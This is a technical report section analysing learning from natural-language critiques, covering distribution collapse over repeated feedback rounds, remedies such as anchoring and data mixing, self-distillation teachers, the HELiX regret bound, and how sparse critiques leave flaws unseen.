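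### Counting the same evidence again

One round of ILF with $\beta$ fixed and $q$ left out of the weights fits $q\,e^{\beta R}$. Suppose that the refinements are close to fresh samples from the current model $\pi_t$, so that $q = \pi_t$. Then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta R(x,y)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_T(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{T\beta R(x,y)}.$$

In the running example, each round multiplies the weight of the good summaries, A and B, by four. The last column gives the forward KL divergence from the prior-weighted target.

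| Rounds | A | B | C | Average reward | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.235 | 0.059 | 0.941 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.738 | 0.246 | 0.015 | 0.985 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.747 | 0.249 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.106 |

The first round reaches the prior-weighted target exactly. By the third round, the model is further from that target than it was before training, although its average reward has risen in every round. The probability of C approaches zero, but A stays three times as likely as B however long training continues, because both receive the same reward.

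In Bayesian terms, every round conditions on the same evidence again. Repeated updating is sound if each round brings new evidence. If critics judge accuracy in the first round and tone in the second, with rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, the result is $\pi_0\,e^{\beta(R_1+R_2)}$, the same as one update on both. Judging accuracy in both rounds would count it twice. Full importance weights would also avoid this double counting, since they lead to the same $p^*$ every time.

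*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proved the recursion for models retrained on outputs that users have selected. In this setup, a user sees $N$ outputs and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{R}$. As $N$ grows, $t$ rounds of retraining become equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at $\beta = t$. Each round can raise an output's probability at most $N$-fold, so a small $N$ slows the process, but the model still converges to the starting model restricted to its highest-reward outputs, provided that these had positive probability at the start. In the example, this limit is $(0.75, 0.25, 0)$.

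When scores never tie, only the highest-scoring output remains in the limit. For example, if a judge gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.99, the ratio of A to B doubles every 50 rounds at $\beta = \ln 4$.

### When the refiner changes good outputs

The three-to-one ratio survives only because refinements were assumed to be fresh samples from the current model. A refiner that stays fixed while the model changes leads somewhere else. Let $\kappa(y_1 \mid y_0)$ be the probability that the critic and refiner together turn $y_0$ into $y_1$. Each round then applies

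$$\pi_{t+1}(y_1\mid x)\propto e^{\beta R(x,y_1)}\sum_{y_0}\pi_t(y_0\mid x)\,\kappa(y_1\mid y_0).$$

Each round applies the same linear map and then rescales, just as power iteration does to find the leading eigenvector of a matrix. Suppose the refiner turns the good summaries A and B into each other 10% of the time, repairs most copies of the bad summary C, and never makes a good summary bad. The model converges to $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ from any starting point. If the refiner instead turns 20% of Bs into A and 5% of As into B, the limit is $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$.

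The final relative probabilities of good outputs depend on what the refiner does to outputs that needed no repair. This matters for ILF because its annotators had to name the most important shortcoming of every summary, including good ones.

### How variety disappears

Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, their model generated 50,000 images, from which they selected 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the model came to produce almost only airplanes. In a second experiment, the reward was the highest probability the classifier assigned to any class. This reward did not target a particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the generated images became steadily less balanced across classes.

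The theorem links the loss of variety to the improvement. The guaranteed gain in each round is proportional to the variance of $e^{R}$ across the model's outputs, so progress slows as the outputs become equally good, and the variance goes to zero.

Finite samples cause a further loss of variety that the recursion leaves out. Suppose a developer draws ten good summaries per round and fits the model to them exactly. Chance alone will shift the ratio of A to B, and once a sample contains no B, the model can never produce B again. The probability that two randomly drawn good summaries differ falls by a tenth per round on average. Population geneticists call this drift. A language model that generalises across thousands of prompts should drift more slowly, but selection does not restore lost variety.

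Hübotter and colleagues found that the teacher's prompt in critique-based training affects how varied the student's outputs are. The prompt already contained feedback and a working solution. When they added the student's original attempt, the trained student's average entropy fell from 0.38 to 0.23 and its accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5%. Before training, the teacher repeated the attempt's error message or other program output in 30% of cases when the prompt included the attempt, compared with 10% when it didn't. They conclude that including the attempt biases the teacher towards it and reduces exploration.

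### Where each remedy ends

A developer can try to stop the collapse in several ways. The sources do not compare the end points of these methods, but they follow from the recursion. The table uses $q = \pi_t$ and $\beta = \ln 4$ in the first round.

| Procedure | End point | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $\pi_0$ restricted to the highest reward | 0.750, 0.250, 0 |
| Full anchoring to the starting model | $\pi_0\,e^{\beta R}$ | 0.706, 0.235, 0.059 |
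| Half anchoring | $\pi_0\,e^{2\beta R}$ | 0.738, 0.246, 0.015 |
| Half of the data from the starting model | a mixture | 0.663, 0.221, 0.116 |
| Halving $\beta$ every round | $\pi_0\,e^{2\beta R}$ | 0.738, 0.246, 0.015 |
| Fresh critiques from the same critic | same as no remedy | 0.750, 0.250, 0 |

Anchoring puts the starting model back into every update. With strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

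$$\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}\,e^{\beta R}\qquad\text{has the fixed point}\qquad \pi_\infty\propto\pi_0\,e^{\beta R/\alpha}.$$

Maximizing a reward objective with two KL penalties, one towards $\pi_0$ and one towards $\pi_t$, gives this update. Any positive $\alpha$ prevents collapse, but repeated rounds converge to a policy with inverse temperature $\beta/\alpha$. A developer who wants the final policy to have inverse temperature $\beta$ must therefore use $\alpha\beta$ in each round.

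Lowering $\beta$ each round works if the values have a finite sum, because the model ends at $\pi_0$ weighted by that sum. Halving $\beta$ each round gives a total of $\beta + \beta/2 + \beta/4 + \dots = 2\beta$. The schedule $\beta, \beta/2, \beta/3, \dots$ has no finite sum, so the model still collapses, only more slowly. If a faulty judge distorts one round, lowering $\beta$ leaves the distortion in the model permanently, whereas half anchoring halves it in every later round.

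Mixing in original data gives every output a minimum probability. If half of each training set comes from the starting model, no output can fall below half of its original probability, so C stays above 0.1 even though it is bad. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of $e^{R}$ still ends up above its starting value. They also bounded how far the model can move from the reference distribution:

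$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_0)\le-\log\big(1-\lambda(N-1)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the ratio of selected data to reference data. The bound applies only if selected data make up less than $1/N$ of the total. For best-of-5 that means less than 20%, and a share of 10% gives a bound of 0.59 nats. In the second CIFAR-10 experiment, a mixture of one third selected and two thirds real images kept the classes roughly balanced while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

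Data from another source can also correct the ratio of A to B. If the added summaries are half A and half B, the model converges to $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, but it learns this balance from the added data, not from the critiques. However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data pulled the model back towards the real distribution but did not protect it against an adversary's selections.

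Collecting fresh critiques each round keeps them relevant, since a retrained model makes new mistakes that old critiques do not mention. But if the critic applies the same standard every round, each round still multiplies the model's distribution by the same reward factor. If critics in different rounds made independent errors, those errors would average out, but the total weight on the critics' shared judgement would still grow with the number of rounds. Dividing $\beta$ by the planned number of rounds would prevent this growth while keeping the averaging.

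The critics may change, too. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models users whose preferences shift with the outputs they see. The equilibrium then depends on both the model and its users, and preference drift is a risk alongside loss of diversity. The paper proposes steering towards a desired equilibrium by choosing the reference data and their share of the mixture, and tests this on image models and on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

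### Several rounds of ILF and of feedback-conditional training

The evidence on repeated rounds of ILF comes from a small experiment in the appendix of a 2023 paper by Scheurer and colleagues. They trained GPT-3 on 100 refinements, had it summarise more posts, and collected new human critiques of those summaries. The instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 wrote the second round of refinements, because the model being trained had not learned to follow instructions. Human evaluators compared the results with those from models trained on the same number of first-round refinements.

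| Multi-round model | Compared with | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, continued training | 100 first-round refinements, then 100 more | 53.2% |
| Two rounds, continued training | 200 first-round refinements at once | 49.4% |
| Three rounds, continued training | 300 first-round refinements at once | 50.9% |
| Two rounds pooled, trained from scratch | 200 first-round refinements at once | 48.9% |
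| Three rounds pooled, trained from scratch | 300 first-round refinements at once | 55.6% |

The standard errors are 1.9 points, so only the last result clearly differs from 50%. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that continued training made the model forget earlier rounds, and that training from scratch on the pooled refinements avoided this. They could not explain why pooling two rounds did not help.

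Pooling also slows the recursion. If every round in the running example retrained the starting model on all the outputs selected so far, three rounds would give $(0.729, 0.243, 0.028)$, with seven times as much of C as without pooling. The limit would be the same. The experiment provides little evidence about such limits, because it had at most three rounds and measured only preference.

The online stage of the feedback-conditional policy fits the recursion more closely, because the model learns from outputs that it wrote under praise in the previous round. If users always ask for the same praise $f^+$, the training objective that Luo and colleagues give for this stage implies

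$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x,f^+)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x,f^+)\,p(f^+\mid x,y).$$

Each round again weights every output's probability by the critic's chance of praising it. In the earlier example of an inconsistent critic, offline training raised the share of correct answers to 52%. One exact online round would raise it to 78% and a second to 92%. Repetition helps here because the critic praises the correct answer most often. In the limit, the model produces only the outputs with the highest praise rate, so it would converge just as completely to a wrong answer if the critic praised that one most often.

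Luo and colleagues found that when the requested praise mentioned conciseness, answers grew shorter over the training steps and the loss became unstable. They think that short answers earned praise for being concise, and that training on them shortened the next answers further. This is what the recursion implies, since a critic who prefers shorter answers shifts the distribution towards them in every round and nothing counteracts the shift. They solved the problem by removing all praise about length, which discarded part of what critics had said they wanted, and answers then grew steadily longer.

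### A teacher that changes with its student

In SDPO, improving the student also changes the teacher. Suppose, as a simplification, that reading the critique always multiplies the probability of output $y$ by the same factor $L(y)$, up to normalisation, and that the student matches its teacher in every round. If the teacher is always the current model, a student starting from $\pi_0$ becomes $\pi_0 L$, then $\pi_0 L^2$, then $\pi_0 L^3$. If the teacher is frozen at the start, the student stays at $\pi_0 L$ after the first round.

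Hübotter and colleagues compared four teachers on competitive programming problems with Qwen3-8B. The third and fourth columns give the best and average accuracy up to step 90, over three training runs.

| Teacher | End point in the simplified model | Best accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | collapse | 36.1% | 29.8% |
| Frozen starting model | $\pi_0 L$ | 48.8% | 44.4% |
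| Moving average of the student | collapse, but slowly | 49.3% | 45.3% |
| Trust region | $\pi_0 L^{1.01}$ | 50.6% | 45.6% |

Training with the current model as teacher eventually diverged. The trust-region teacher combines the starting and current teachers:

$$\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,f)\propto\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,f)^{1-\alpha}\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,f)^{\alpha}.$$

Setting the student equal to this teacher gives the fixed point $\pi_0 L^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. At the $\alpha = 0.01$ used in the experiment, this is almost the same as the frozen teacher's fixed point. The moving-average teacher shifts its parameters 1% of the way towards the student's at each step, which delays the compounding but doesn't bound it. In the simplified model, the teacher gains roughly one extra factor of $L$ every hundred steps, so a comparison that ends at step 90 is too short to show whether this becomes a problem.

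The simplified model leaves out one benefit of repetition. Students eventually became more accurate than the initial teacher, perhaps partly because a better student supplies more of the working solutions that the teacher receives as feedback. $L$ then changes during training, and later rounds bring new evidence.

A fixed teacher has drawbacks too. *DualOPSD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained students against a frozen teacher that had the reference solution in its prompt. On Qwen3-4B, the forward KL divergence between teacher and student grew elevenfold over 100 steps, and accuracy on three sets of competition problems levelled off near 22.5%. *DualOPSD* then let the teacher adapt to the student after each step. Adapting it directly raised accuracy to 29.8% but made the teacher less sensitive to the solution. The full method preserves that sensitivity by setting the teacher's target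 to the updated student multiplied by a power of $L$, which comes from the frozen starting model. This raised accuracy to 34.8%.

This fixes the effect of the extra information, but not the distribution it applies to. In the simplified model, the student would gain another power of $L$ each round and eventually collapse. Accuracy was still rising when training ended at step 100, so the experiment does not show where the method would settle.

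## How much a critique must reveal for learning to be possible

More rounds of critique help only if the critiques carry new information about what the developer wants. In the first section's example, the critic never saw summary B, so the comments left the target undetermined. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) works out when critiques are enough to find good outputs and how many are needed.

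### Hypotheses and a verifier

In their framework, an agent repeatedly answers one prompt. Each output $y$ earns a reward $R(y)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only a critique $f$. A hypothesis $\eta$ is a text that describes the task fully enough to determine the reward $R_\eta(y)$ of every output and the distribution $p_\eta(f \mid y)$ of critiques. For the boyfriend post, one hypothesis might be that a good summary mentions his earlier lies, and another that it should be a single sentence. The agent has to find the true hypothesis, $\eta^*$.

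One of Xu and colleagues' three assumptions is that the agent knows the reward mapping, so given a hypothesis it can work out how good any output would be. In practice, a language model can do this by judging a summary against a written description of what the reader wants. The agent does not need to know how the critic chooses words.

The agent also has a verifier, which checks whether a hypothesis fits a critique. Formally, the verifier is a loss $\ell(y, f, \eta)$ between 0 and 1, which is 0 if hypothesis $\eta$ is consistent with critique $f$ of output $y$. For example, a critique that asks for more detail would count against the one-sentence hypothesis. The verifier does not measure whether the output is good or the hypothesis is true. Xu and colleagues compare it to a unit test, which can show that a program is wrong but cannot prove it correct.

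Finally, the critiques are unbiased:

$$\eta \in \arg\min_{\eta'}\; \mathbb{E}_{f\sim p_\eta(\cdot\mid y)}\big[\ell(y,f,\eta')\big]\quad\text{for every } y \text{ and } \eta.$$

In words, if $\eta$ is true, no other hypothesis fits the critiques better on average. Individual critiques can be wrong as long as the errors do not systematically favour a false hypothesis.

Unbiasedness keeps the agent from discarding the true hypothesis, but false hypotheses can still tie with it. A critic who answers every summary with "Thanks!" is unbiased, because every hypothesis fits that comment equally well. Whether the agent eventually rules out the false hypotheses depends on how much information the critiques reveal and how much of it the verifier detects.

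Xu and colleagues give an example, for another purpose, that shows how a verifier can lose information. A coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and after each bet the agent hears "match" or "miss". The verifier's loss is 1 if the hypothesis makes the result impossible, and 0 otherwise. A match after a bet on heads rules out probability 0. But no result separates 0.1 from 0.5, because every result is possible under both. Counting the matches would soon tell them apart. Identifiability therefore depends on the verifier as well as the critic.

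### The transfer eluder dimension

Xu and colleagues measure how much critiques reveal by adapting the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for learning from rewards. The new measure is how long an agent can keep finding outputs whose rewards remain uncertain after the earlier critiques.

Let $\Delta(\eta \mid \eta', y)$ be the expected loss of hypothesis $\eta$ on critiques of $y$ when $\eta'$ is true, minus the lowest expected loss of any hypothesis. It is zero if those critiques give no reason to reject $\eta$. An output $y$ is independent of earlier outputs $y_1,\dots,y_n$ at scale $\epsilon$ if some pair of hypotheses satisfies

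$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta(\eta\mid\eta',y_i)\le\epsilon^2\qquad\text{but}\qquad |R_\eta(y)-R_{\eta'}(y)|>\epsilon.$$

A new output is independent of earlier ones if two hypotheses fit the earlier critiques about equally well but predict different rewards for the new output. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every output is independent of those before it, at a common scale no smaller than a chosen $\epsilon$. "Transfer" refers to the two different quantities in the condition, the critiques the agent observes and the rewards it needs to predict.

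If the critic writes random text, the dimension is infinite. The comments never distinguish two hypotheses that disagree about an output, so the same output can appear in the sequence without limit.

Xu and colleagues use a chain of reasoning to illustrate more useful critiques. The agent must find a hidden sequence of $L$ correct steps, each from $S$ options, and earns a reward of 1 only if every step is correct. With 10 options and 5 steps, this is like opening a five-digit combination lock. The second and third columns of the table follow their results, up to constants. The last two columns are this report's own calculations for the lock. They give the number of tries the best strategy needs in the worst case and the average information in the first critique when all codes are equally likely.

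| What the critique gives | Order of the dimension | Lock | Tries, worst case | Bits in first critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether everything is right | $S^L$ | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.0002 |
| Position of the first wrong step | $SL$ | 50 | 46 | 0.5 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 5 | 6 | 3.7 |
| The full correct sequence | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16.6 |

Identifying the code takes 16.6 bits. A verdict of "wrong" on the first try rules out only one of the 100,000 possible codes. If the critic names the first wrong position, the agent can settle the digits one at a time, with at most nine wrong guesses for each. A correction makes those guesses unnecessary. In a second example, the agent must find a hidden string of $L$ zeros and ones. A critic who says which bits are right reduces the dimension from the order of $2^L$ to 1.

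### HELiX and its regret bound

Xu and colleagues prove that an agent can learn from such critiques by giving an algorithm, HELiX (Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration). In each round, the agent discards every hypothesis whose average verifier loss is too far above the lowest. If some output is best under all the remaining hypotheses, the agent writes it. Otherwise, it picks the hypothesis under which the highest reward is possible and writes the output that would earn that reward if the hypothesis were true. If the reward turns out to be low, the critique should provide evidence against that hypothesis.

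Regret measures performance. It is the total reward lost over $T$ rounds compared with always writing the best output. The bound for HELiX is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\tilde O\Big(T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{\dim_{TE}}\Big),$$

where $N$ is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart, $\dim_{TE}$ is the transfer eluder dimension, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Since $T^{3/4}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per round goes to zero when the dimension is finite. The number of hypotheses enters only through its logarithm, so the agent can consider a vast number of them. If the agent knows the reward mapping only to within $\delta$, the average loss may stay as high as about $2\delta$.

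The exponent 3/4 comes from the weak assumptions about the verifier. To avoid discarding the true hypothesis by chance, the agent must tolerate a total excess loss that grows like $\sqrt T$, so false hypotheses survive longer. For verifiers with more structure, such as a squared error, a nearly constant tolerance is enough, and the regret grows like $\sqrt T$. Halving the average loss then takes about four times as many rounds, instead of sixteen times as many under the general bound.

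The bound describes a rate of learning and is very loose for small problems. With 100,000 hypotheses, a dimension of 5 and the constants from the proof, it drops below the trivial limit of $T$ only after about 370,000 rounds, while an agent with reliable corrections opens the lock in six tries. The gap is this large because the proof covers any noisy verifier with a bounded loss.

Xu and colleagues also prove that, in one important case, critiques are no harder to learn from than rewards. They call feedback discriminative if a constant $C$ exists such that

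$$\big(R_\eta(y)-R_{\eta'}(y)\big)^2\le C\,\Delta(\eta'\mid\eta,y)\quad\text{for every } y,\ \eta \text{ and } \eta'.$$

When a hypothesis disagrees with the true one about an output's reward, critiques of that output provide the verifier with evidence against it. Under this condition, the transfer eluder dimension, computed with the loss $C\ell$, is at most the ordinary eluder dimension for rewards. Scaling the loss by $C$ multiplies the main term of the regret bound by $\sqrt C$, so if the critiques only faintly reflect the reward and $C$ is 100, that term is ten times as large.

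A problem can have a high dimension and still be easy to learn, as an example from Xu and colleagues shows. Suppose the critic names the best output whatever the agent writes, and the rewards of all other outputs are arbitrary. The critiques never reveal those rewards, so the dimension is unbounded. But HELiX needs only one critique, because all the remaining hypotheses have the same best output. The dimension therefore gives an upper bound on regret but not a lower bound, and Xu and colleagues leave finding a matching lower bound as an open problem.

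### Battleship and Minesweeper

No program can list every hypothesis that a text might express, so the practical version of HELiX has a language model write a few hypotheses that fit the history, propose an output for each, and score every output under every hypothesis. If one output has the top score under every hypothesis, the agent chooses it. Otherwise, it chooses the output with the highest single score.

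Xu and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on two grid games. In Battleship, the agent has 20 shots to sink three hidden ships, and after each shot it learns what it hit and sees a map of past shots. In Minesweeper, it has 20 turns to uncover the safe squares, and each uncovered square shows the number of adjacent mines. The agent never sees its score. HELiX collected more reward in both games than the same model did when it wrote one hypothesis and one move per turn. It also did better than a version of HELiX that always explored.

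HELiX used about four times as many tokens as the simple baseline, and Xu and colleagues did not give the baseline the same budget, so extra computation may explain part of HELiX's gain over the baseline. It does not explain the gain over the version that always explored, because that version used even more tokens.

The team also examined ten Battleship games by hand and found that the model's hypotheses included the true one in 96% of steps. The model had only three hypotheses at a time and there are a great many possible boards, so "true" presumably means that a partial guess, such as where a ship continues, was right. One printed transcript includes a hypothesis about a two-cell ship, but the game as described has only ships of three, four and five cells.

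The games test the algorithm, but not the claim that richer critiques speed up learning. Testing that claim would require running the same agent with different kinds of feedback, such as its score alone. The games' feedback is also much easier to interpret than a person's remarks about a summary, because it consists of fixed messages and maps.

### Low regret is not the intended distribution

HELiX leaves the language model's weights unchanged, and its guarantee is about regret. A model can have low regret and still be far from the target distribution. In the running example, an agent that always writes summary A has no regret but matches neither target.

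The two goals conflict. The reward-only target at $\beta = \ln 4$ has an average reward of 0.889, so the regret of a model that matched it exactly would grow by 0.111 per round. This growth is linear in $T$, so the regret would eventually exceed any bound of order $T^{3/4}$. An agent that satisfies the bound has to stop writing C almost entirely, whatever $\beta$ the developer chose.

The infinite dimension in the counterexample is appropriate when the aim is to recover $p^*$ rather than to avoid regret. If the critic replies to every draft by naming A as a best summary, the agent has enough information to avoid regret, but it cannot tell whether B is as good as A or as bad as C, so $p^*$ remains undetermined.

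HELiX also chooses which outputs the critic sees, while ILF submits whatever the model writes. Xu and colleagues point out that prompting a model with its history of critiques resembles acting on a single hypothesis that fits those critiques. They conjecture that this approach has no general regret guarantee, because the model may never try the outputs that would expose an error.

Another difference is that HELiX can use a critique when it answers the same prompt again, whereas a trained model has to answer new prompts. Xu and colleagues extend their analysis to prompts that change from round to round, but the hypotheses must describe what links the prompts. For a thousand unrelated locks, the dimension would be a thousand times as large, and a full demonstration for one lock would give no information about the next.

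*Critique-GRPO* (2025) uses an earlier version of the framework to justify a reinforcement learning method in which the model refines its answers with critiques. It derives an exponential reduction in the number of samples for reasoning tasks. This supports the idea that critiques contain more information than rewards. But the regret bound applies to an agent that keeps track of hypotheses and explores, so we would need a separate proof that a network trained by gradient steps uses the information equally well.

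### Earlier theories of reactions and explanations

The earlier paper *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) studies hidden rewards without language models. An agent acts and observes a reaction, such as a signal from a brain-computer interface, but never the reward behind it. The agent jointly learns a decoder $\psi$, which estimates rewards from reactions, and a policy that maximises those estimates.

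The central assumption is conditional independence: once the hidden reward is known, the reaction depends on neither the prompt nor the output. A short calculation shows why this helps. Let the reward be 0 or 1, and let $\bar\psi_0$ and $\bar\psi_1$ be the decoder's average estimates in the two cases. Then for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\psi(f)]=\bar\psi_0+(\bar\psi_1-\bar\psi_0)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R].$$

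Even an inaccurate decoder ranks policies correctly as long as $\bar\psi_1 > \bar\psi_0$, because its mistakes affect all policies in the same way. The agent still needs other information to tell which kind of reaction means success, or it could swap the two meanings and learn to fail. Reactions to success and failure must also differ enough for learning to be efficient. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2024) lists this as a second condition, and restates conditional independence as zero mutual information between the reaction and the prompt and output, given the reward.

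A useful critique cannot meet the independence condition, though a sigh or a smile might. The request to drop "committed" makes sense only for a summary that contains the word, so the critique reveals which draft it is about. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) addresses feedback that contains such information about the output. But this line of work still aims to decode a reward, and Xu and colleagues object that it treats the rest of the feedback as a distraction. In the lock example, the rest of the feedback reduces the number of tries from 100,000 to six.

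Discriminative feature feedback comes closer to using the content of a critique. Dasgupta and colleagues introduced it in 2018, according to *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022). When a learner misclassifies an item because it resembles an earlier one, the teacher gives the right label and names a feature that distinguishes the two. For example, the teacher might say that an animal is a zebra, not a horse, because it has stripes.

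In *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020), Dasgupta and Sabato proved an upper bound on mistakes that does not depend on the number of features, even with an imperfect teacher. Suppose that a single yes-or-no feature out of a million determines the label. A learner that sees only labels can be forced into 19 mistakes before it finds the feature, but a teacher who names the feature ends the search. The correction in the reasoning example likewise makes the number of options at each step irrelevant. However, the older setting avoids the problem of interpretation, because the teacher chooses from a list of features that the learner already understands.

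### When a critique teaches more than the full solution

In the reasoning example, a full demonstration is the most informative feedback and a right-or-wrong verdict the least. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found a different order when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems. One version learned by GRPO from a reward of 0 or 1. Two others learned by self-distillation from a teacher that saw either a reference solution or a step-by-step critique of the student's attempt. The table shows accuracy on 30 test problems, with 12 answers to each.

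| Feedback | Average accuracy | Majority answer correct | At least one answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong (GRPO) | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

Average accuracy was 5.27 points higher with the critique than with the reference solution, and 16.11 points higher than with the binary reward. The weak result for the binary reward fits the theory. Kara and Ersoy chose problems that the starting model solved in fewer than 5 of 16 attempts. If the model solves a problem one time in sixteen, all eight attempts in a GRPO group fail about 60% of the time, and the group then provides no signal.

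The order of the other two methods does not contradict the theory, because the critique revealed at least as much as a demonstration. The critic, a frozen 32-billion-parameter model (QwQ-32B), had access to the reference solution. For a wrong attempt, its instructions were to copy the correct steps, replace the first wrong one, and continue to the final answer. The teacher therefore received a complete solution and the location of the error.

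One of the printed examples shows how much the critic took from the reference solution. The question is how many solutions the equation $2x + 3y = 763$ has. The student looked for integer solutions and answered that there are infinitely many, which is correct for the question as printed. The critic called this an error because the student had not required $x$ and $y$ to be non-negative, and gave the reference answer of 127. That requirement is not in the question, so the critic must have got it from the reference solution.

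The two solutions differed mainly in how closely they matched the student's wording. As in SDPO, the teacher scored the student's own attempt token by token. A reference solution usually takes another route or uses other notation, so the teacher assigned lower probability to almost all of the student's tokens, even in an entirely correct attempt. The critique repeated the student's correct steps, so the teacher assigned those tokens higher probability, and its probabilities fell sharply only around the error. This effect cannot arise in Xu and colleagues' framework, because a suitable verifier treats paraphrases as equivalent. The distillation loss has no such verifier, so it penalizes different wording as if it were a disagreement.

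Kara and Ersoy also varied how much of the attempt the critic repeated. When the critic only wrote that a solution was correct, without copying it, the teacher again made the student's correct tokens less likely. When the critic quoted the wrong step before correcting it, the teacher made the wrong tokens more likely. Kara and Ersoy suspect that the model tends to copy text already in its prompt. This would also explain why Hübotter and colleagues got worse results when they showed the teacher the student's original attempt. However, the evidence for these variations is plots of token probabilities for individual attempts, not results from separately trained students.

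The accuracy gains are uncertain. The 5.27 points correspond to 19 more correct answers out of 360, and the critique-trained model found a correct answer at least once for only one more problem than the model trained with reference solutions. For each measure, Kara and Ersoy also chose whichever of seven checkpoints scored best on the test problems, which inflates the scores. The critique-trained model's lead of 58 correct answers over the model trained with a binary reward is less likely to be noise.

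Results from Tian and colleagues also suggest that the amount of information alone does not determine how much a student learns. They replaced the teacher's reference solutions, which averaged 657 tokens, with short hints. The vaguest hint named only the area of mathematics and the type of object, in about 18 tokens. Over three training runs, students taught with this hint outperformed those taught with full solutions by an average of 0.96 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.49 points for an 8-billion-parameter model. There was no difference for the smallest model, which had 1.7 billion parameters. These gains are small, but such a hint rules out hardly any answers, so under the theory it should have been far less useful than the solution.

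## Too few critiques, or critiques of too few outputs

A critique can be very informative and still cover only one output for one prompt. In the 2023 summarisation study by Scheurer and colleagues, annotators critiqued one summary for each of 5,000 Reddit posts, naming one shortcoming in each. A model then wrote five refinements of each summary. Any of these numbers can be too small, and each shortage violates a different condition for consistency.

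| What is scarce | Number in the study | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,000 | The training set represents the prompts that users will send |
| Outputs per prompt | 1 | The critic sees every kind of output that matters |
| Flaws named per output | 1 | An output without a complaint is free of that flaw |
| Refinements per critique | 5 | The sample is large enough for importance weights to correct it |

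Training on more prompts helped in this study. A model trained on 100 refinements beat the annotators' own summaries 19.6% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the model trained on 5,000. The model trained on 100 still performed worse than the instruction-tuned model that wrote the refinements. The source of the data also mattered. A reward model trained on about 64,000 comparisons from an earlier project predicted the annotators' preferences with 63.8% accuracy, while one of the same size trained on 5,000 of the annotators' own comparisons reached 69.6%, although the two used different loss functions.

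### Flaws too rare to turn up

A flaw that affects a share $r$ of outputs is absent from a random sample of $n$ outputs with probability $(1-r)^n$. If it affects one output in 1,000, a sample of 100 has a 9.5% chance of containing it, and a sample of 5,000 has a 99.3% chance.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an event becomes rarer as the sample grows. If the expected number of cases in the sample approaches a finite number $c$, the probability that the sample contains none is close to $e^{-c}$, and an estimate of the event's probability cannot be consistent. Successful training likewise makes flaws rarer. Each time it halves a flaw's frequency, the developer needs about twice as many critiques for the same chance of seeing the flaw again.

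The number of prompts also matters. Suppose a developer has 100 prompts and collects critiques of 50 outputs for each. A flaw that occurs at random in one output in 1,000 has a 99.3% chance of appearing among the 5,000 outputs. If the flaw instead always appears on one kind of prompt, which makes up one prompt in 1,000, the chance falls to 9.5%, because extra outputs for the same prompt don't help find it. Critiquing one output for each of 5,000 prompts gives a 99.3% chance in both cases, but the critic then sees no alternatives for the same prompt. In the running example, where the starting model writes summary B 20% of the time, a critic who reads one summary misses B 80% of the time.

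A critic may also see a flaw and not mention it. If a flaw affects one output in 1,000 and is the worst problem in a fifth of those, a critic who names only the worst problem in each output will mention it on average once in 5,000 outputs. The chance that it appears in at least one of 5,000 critiques is 63%.

### When the critic leaves a flaw unmentioned

Of the critiques in the summarisation study, 77% concerned coverage (whether the summary included the important information), 16% accuracy, 5% coherence and 2% something else. More than 16% of the summaries may have been inaccurate, because a summary with both a gap and an error received only one critique.

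Annotators also reported whether there was another important shortcoming to mention, and for 92% of the critiques they said there was none. If these answers are right and every accuracy critique named a fault, between 16% and 24% of the summaries had an important inaccuracy. However, the answers are self-reports by people who had just chosen one flaw to write about, and ILF's training algorithm does not use them.

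When a critic doesn't mention a flaw, the flaw may still be there. Suppose, for example, that 80% of summaries omit something important, 30% contain a fabrication, and the two flaws are independent. The critic points out any omission, and mentions a fabrication only when there is no omission. A complaint about an omission is then equally likely whether or not the summary also contains a fabrication, so by Bayes' rule the probability of a fabrication is still 30% after the complaint. A learner that treats the critic's silence about fabrication as approval would set that probability to zero.

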